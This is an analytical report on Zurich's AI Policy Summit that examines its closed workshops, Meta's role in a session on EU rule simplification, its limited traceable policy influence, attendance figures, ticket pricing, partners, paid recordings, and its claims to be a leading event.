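The workshops take place in private on the second day. In 2025 RegHorizon applied the Chatham House Rule to all of that day's discussions, which means participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An official can suggest an idea without committing a government to it, but outsiders cannot tell whether a proposal came from a regulator, a professor or a company with money at stake.

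The Canton of Zurich's session at the 2024 summit covered regulatory sandboxes. The EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one, so many governments needed to design one. Switzerland isn't in the EU and has no such duty, but Zurich had been running a sandbox for three years and was offering its experience to those governments. Raphael von Thiessen planned to compare designs and report on the first AI Sandbox Summit, which had brought together seven European countries. At the 2022 summit, an official from the Danish Business Authority had also shared Denmark's experience with its sandbox.

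One of the 2025 sessions was intended to contribute to a government project. Maya Dougoud, a professor at the University of Applied Sciences in Fribourg, led a round table on equity in digital services, covering who can access them, who uses them and who creates them. According to the abstract, its conclusions would contribute to a project of the Federal Chancellery, the office that supports the Swiss cabinet (the Federal Council), for presentation to the cabinet in 2026. This plan is unusually specific for the summit, but the abstract was written before the session, and the conclusions could have a major influence on the project or almost none.

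The third workshop, led by Laura Galindo-Romero of Meta, was the most contentious. It was about simplifying the EU's digital rules, particularly through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. It covered the EU AI Act, the general data protection law and the directive on privacy in electronic communications. Participants were to work in small groups, using a "solutions framework", to find and rank recommendations for "a more innovation-enabling environment in Europe". The Commission was collecting comments on the omnibus at the time and published its proposals less than seven weeks later.

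The objection to Meta leading the workshop is that all three laws apply to it, and it could gain a good deal from loosening them. Whoever leads a workshop chooses the questions, the exercises and usually the wording of the summary. A campaigner who thought that data protection law needed stricter enforcement would have had trouble making that case in an exercise on simplification. The Chatham House Rule adds to the problem because outsiders can't see who objected. A recommendation from a workshop at ETH also sounds more independent than the same recommendation from Meta's office in Brussels.

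On the other hand, companies often know best where laws overlap, for example when two laws require separate assessments of the same system. Regulators need that information, and asking Meta is an obvious way to get it. Meta can also lobby the Commission outside the summit, often with no critic in the room, whereas in Zurich an academic or an official could respond. The public programme named Meta as the workshop's leader, so participants knew who was running it.

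These are good reasons to hear from Meta, but weaker reasons to let it run the session alone. Adding a co-leader from a data protection authority or a campaign group would have removed most of the objection while still letting participants draw on Meta's knowledge. The summit has invited many people from both kinds of organization. Meta had also led a closed session the year before on responsibility for open-source AI models, when it was publishing such models itself.

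The Geneva summit faces a similar problem with sponsors. UVEK and EDA offered a place on a panel in the official programme to companies that paid at least 250,000 francs. In a later press release on berufsbildung-schweiz.ch, the federal government promised that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. People can at least judge the programme against that public promise.

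### Has the summit influenced any rules?

No law, strategy or official report has come to light that cites the summit or takes up one of its proposals, which would be the easiest evidence of the summit's influence to recognise. The Council of Europe's two news items mention the summit, but they only report what the Council's own staff said there.

The planning papers for the Geneva AI summit list ETH Zurich, EPFL, ITU, IBM and Swisscom as interested in helping. They don't mention the AI Policy Summit or RegHorizon, although some of the officials involved have spoken in Zurich. The departments took outside suggestions through the Plateforme Tripartite, a public forum that the Federal Office of Communications runs and anyone can join. By December 2025, the departments had received more than 80 topic suggestions from the forum and from federal offices. The papers don't identify the senders,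 so RegHorizon may have been one of them.

This is only weak evidence against influence. Most of the papers deal with whether Switzerland should host the summit and how to pay for it, so there was no particular reason to mention a policy conference in them. They also show that ETH has a more direct route to the government. Its president, Joël Mesot, told the communications department that Swiss companies and other organisations could fill the gap in the budget, and offered to help.

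Some influence would leave no trace. Katharina Frey of the foreign ministry contributed to the closed session on sovereign AI in 2024, and by June 2026 she was explaining the Geneva summit to journalists, as ThePrint reports. She may well have taken an idea from that session to Geneva. But officials like Frey and Schneider attend many meetings, and even they might struggle to say where an idea came from. The Chatham House Rule only partly explains the lack of public credit, because it protects the speakers but doesn't stop a government from crediting the event.

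The April workshop at GenAI Zürich has a much easier link to trace. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) records that the organisers combined the discussion with 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. They sent a report to the Plateforme Tripartite on 13 April, twelve days after the workshop, and anyone can now compare it with the Geneva programme. The AI Policy Summit's flash report on its 2025 edition took five months and was not addressed to any such body. The 2026 edition had an obvious reason to send its conclusions to the Plateforme, since its themes included priorities for Geneva.

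## How many people does the summit reach, and who can take part?

The organisers usually publish how many countries participants came from, but rarely how many people took part. The only total found so far is for 2023, when SATW reported over 1,000 participants, 300 AI experts and 52 speakers, online and in Zurich combined. SATW doesn't explain who counted as an expert or whether the 300 were among the 1,000.

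| Year | Countries | Participants | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No figure found | No figure found | Free |
| 2021 | No figure found | No figure found | Free |
| 2022 | More than 80 | No figure found | Free |
| 2023 | 109 | Over 1,000 | Paid library |
| 2024 | 86 | No figure found | Paid library |
| 2025 | 106 | No figure found | Paid library |

The country figures come from RegHorizon. For 2022, an SATW event listing gives a more exact figure of 82 countries. No attendance figures were found for September 2026.

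### What the country figures show

Anyone can watch the first day online for free, so a single viewer can add a country to the total. The 2023 participants came from 109 countries, an average of about nine per country, but a large share must have come from Switzerland. If half did, the other countries averaged fewer than five participants each, and many probably had one or two.

This also makes the changes from year to year hard to interpret. The absence of just 23 people could have caused the fall from 109 countries to 86 in 2024. It is unclear whether RegHorizon counts everyone who registered or only those who watched, and the two numbers can differ widely for a free webinar.

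Figures for the Zurich AI Festival, the week of events that has included the summit since 2025, suggest that the online audience is important to the summit's reach. Greater Zurich Area's *Zurich AI Festival 2026* (2026) reports more than 6,500 participants from 78 countries for the whole 2025 festival, while RegHorizon reports 106 countries for the summit alone. One event can't draw on more countries than the festival it belongs to, so the two organisers must have counted differently. Most likely, the festival counted only people who attended in person, while the summit also counted those who took part online. If so, at least 28 of the summit's 106 countries were represented only online.

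RegHorizon describes the summit as bringing together people "from over 100 countries" each year. This was true in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2022 or 2024. The average for the four years is about 96, so "around 100" would be fair.

### Who attends?

RegHorizon publishes charts of participants' affiliations, and for 2022 it also listed participating organisations by sector. The list included government representatives from nine countries, 15 academic and professional bodies, nine companies, and eight civil society and intergovernmental organisations. It is a better guide to the speakers than to the audience, because eight of the nine companies and all eight civil society and intergovernmental organisations had someone on the programme.

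AlgorithmWatch took part in panels from 2021 to 2023, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a digital rights group in Washington, had two people on a 2022 panel. Neither group appears among the listed speakers for 2024 or 2025, and no similar campaign group took their place. Of the about 50 speakers listed for 2025, at least 15 worked for companies, including two each from Meta and Microsoft. The list still included many academics and officials, but its civil society speakers came mostly from research institutes and foundations, which are less likely than campaigners to challenge a company on the same panel.

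### Tickets and invitations

In 2025, ETH Zurich sold first-day tickets for 299, 149 or 79, presumably in Swiss francs, depending on the ticket type, with lunch included. The second day cost 249, plus 49 for a networking lunch. People could watch the first day online for free by registering through Zoom. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, apparently hosted the registration.

People abroad can watch the summit's speeches on a free broadcast, and the organisers also advertise online chats. To join the small groups that discuss problems and draft recommendations on the second day, they have to buy a ticket and travel to Switzerland. The summit's global audience therefore mainly follows the speeches and panels.

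Access to the second day has become easier for people who can get to Zurich. In 2023 the round tables were by invitation only, though people could request an invitation on ETH Zurich's registration form. The organisers promised to share the main findings with everyone who had registered, including those online. The workshops in 2024 were also by invitation.

Sources for 2025 conflict on who could attend the second day. *6th AI Policy Summit 2025* (2025), a listing by eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on online trade, called the day "exclusive, invitation-only", while ETH was selling tickets for it. The description was probably left over from an earlier year, since it closely matches the 2023 wording. RegHorizon's 2025 programme kept the phrase "closed-door" but dropped the statement that people needed an invitation.

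The dinner for speakers and partners after the first day was also by invitation, but a "VIP leader pass" for 1,499 included it, along with both days of the summit and a "premium networking experience". Ordinary tickets for both days cost at most 548, so the buyer paid about 950 more, mostly to spend time with the speakers. Many conferences sell something similar, but it is more awkward when the speakers include people who enforce the EU AI Act, because the companies they supervise can easily afford the pass and campaign groups often can't.

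For 2026, the British-Swiss Chamber of Commerce offered its members tickets to the first day for 199.50 francs, a third less than the highest price in 2025. The chamber called the offer "exclusive" but published a "general partner code" on a public page, so non-members may have been able to use it too.

### Partners and funding

The summit has many partners, which help in different ways. The Council of Europe lent its name, UNESCO and ITU supplied speakers, and the British-Swiss Chamber of Commerce advertised the event to its members. None of this shows that they also gave money.

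RegHorizon divided its 2023 partners into "strategic" and "communication" partners. According to Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, the strategic partners included the canton of Zurich's economic office, SATW, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the University of Zurich. SATW's partnership is another reason not to treat its attendance figures as independent.

The University of Zurich took part through its Digital Society Initiative (DSI), which studies how digital technology changes society. The DSI described itself as a strategic partner in 2023, when its director, Florent Thouvenin, moderated the first panel. In 2024 it announced another partnership and invited its readers to attend. Neither notice mentions money, so the DSI's known contributions are a moderator and some publicity.

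The summit has no known financial sponsors. Some of its partners may well be sponsors, since "partner" often means sponsor, but RegHorizon's descriptions of its partnerships give no sums or terms. The festival is more open about its partnerships, and Greater Zurich Area advertises packages that include visibility, joint marketing and exclusive invitations. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported the festival in 2025, but that doesn't make it a sponsor of the summit.

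Ticket sales probably don't cover the costs. If 200 people had paid the full 299 francs for the first day in 2025, they would have brought in just under 60,000 francs. The organisers would have had to use that to pay for catering, staff, the broadcast and perhaps some speakers' travel. ETH may provide the hall for free, RegHorizon may treat a loss as marketing, and partners may make up the difference. No published accounts show which of these happens, or whether any company that paid also got a place on a panel.

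The organisers could settle most of this by publishing a short list of each partner's contribution and whether it came with a speaking slot. That would be useful for any conference, especially one that advertises its neutrality.

### The Zurich AI Festival

The festival began in 2025. Its founders are the ETH AI Center and Greater Zurich Area, the agency that tries to attract foreign companies to the region. The canton and Zurich Tourism joined them as co-founders, and the city supports the festival. According to Greater Zurich Area, the first edition had 26 events at 17 locations, with more than 300 speakers, and 48% of the audience was international. The organisers expected around 7,000 participants in 2026.

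The festival's promoters give the summit less prominence than RegHorizon, which calls it a flagship of the festival. In its press release for the first edition, Greater Zurich Area (2025) called the AI+X Summit the "scientific centerpiece" and didn't mention the AI Policy Summit, although it described responsible AI as the festival's central theme. DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, also describes the week as "anchored by the AI+X Summit" in *Zurich AI Festival 2026*.

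The policy summit still benefits from the arrangement, because executives and researchers who come to Zurich for the larger festival can arrive early or stay on for the summit. The festival's 2026 programme also listed "global regulation" as one of its new topics. The festival benefits too, because the summit brings regulators and diplomats, who might not travel to Zurich for robots and start-ups.

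### Reports and recordings

The organisers have usually published something after the event: a "summary publication" for 2020, a summary report for 2023, key takeaways for 2024 and the flash report for 2025, which RegHorizon offers as a free download. In 2022 and 2024 the organisers advertised the chance to contribute to a publication by "a world-class university" as a benefit of attending.

The recordings have become harder to get. In 2022, RegHorizon put all of them on YouTube and let people download the speakers' presentations. Its video library now has free and premium sections, and the editions from 2023 onwards are premium. The company charges a "nominal membership fee" for the 2025 discussions, but its announcement doesn't include the amount.

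Anyone could watch Kilian Gross explain the enforcement of the EU AI Act for free on the day, but they have to pay to check later what he said. RegHorizon has costs to cover, and a paid library may be one of the few ways to earn money from people who watch online for free. But many of the speakers are public officials talking about public rules, and a fee keeps out some of the people the free broadcast was meant to reach. A researcher who wants to cite a speech from 2025 must also join the library or rely on someone else's summary.

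One compromise would be to publish transcripts of the officials' speeches for free and charge for the rest. RegHorizon already publishes other free material, including a podcast called *Navigating AI*. In one episode, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American charitable foundation, discusses how to include civil society in AI.

### Press coverage and the claim to be "leading"

Independent reporting on the summit is very scarce. After the 2026 festival, the Swiss technology magazine Netzwoche published *Wie Menschen KI formen und KI die Gesellschaft prägt* (2026), about the AI+X Summit, which included a panel on robotics and a robot arm that poured water and alcohol-free beer. We found no comparable news report on the AI Policy Summit.

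Nearly all the fuller accounts of the summit come from people or organisations involved in it, such as SATW, ITU, the Council of Europe and Nicolas Zahn. Even Digital Watch belongs to DiploFoundation, whose director has spoken at several editions. These accounts can be accurate, and SATW's is detailed, but those involved had little reason to ask whether the summit was worth attending.

RegHorizon's claims about the summit's standing have grown. After the 2025 edition, it wrote that the summit "has been recognized as a leading AI policy event in Europe", but did not say by whom. By June 2026, it had added "and globally", and a heading on the same page read "Europe's leading AI policy event". The British-Swiss Chamber of Commerce also calls the summit "a leading European platform", in an advertisement that repeats much of the organisers' wording.

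Attendance doesn't support the stronger claim. ZHAW counts about 2,000 participants at the AI+X Summit, roughly twice the policy summit's only known total, which included online viewers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance. That comparison is a bit unfair to a conference organised by a small company and a research centre, because the UN dialogue was a meeting for governments, which had a duty or at least a strong reason to send people.

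The organisers could reasonably answer that who attends a policy event matters more than how many do. Few conferences of this size attract a lead negotiator of the EU AI Act, a UN under-secretary-general and a former White House adviser within three years. That is a fair basis for calling the summit "a leading" event, since the phrase is loose. Calling it "Europe's leading" event ranks it above every competitor on the continent, but RegHorizon doesn't compare it with any of them.
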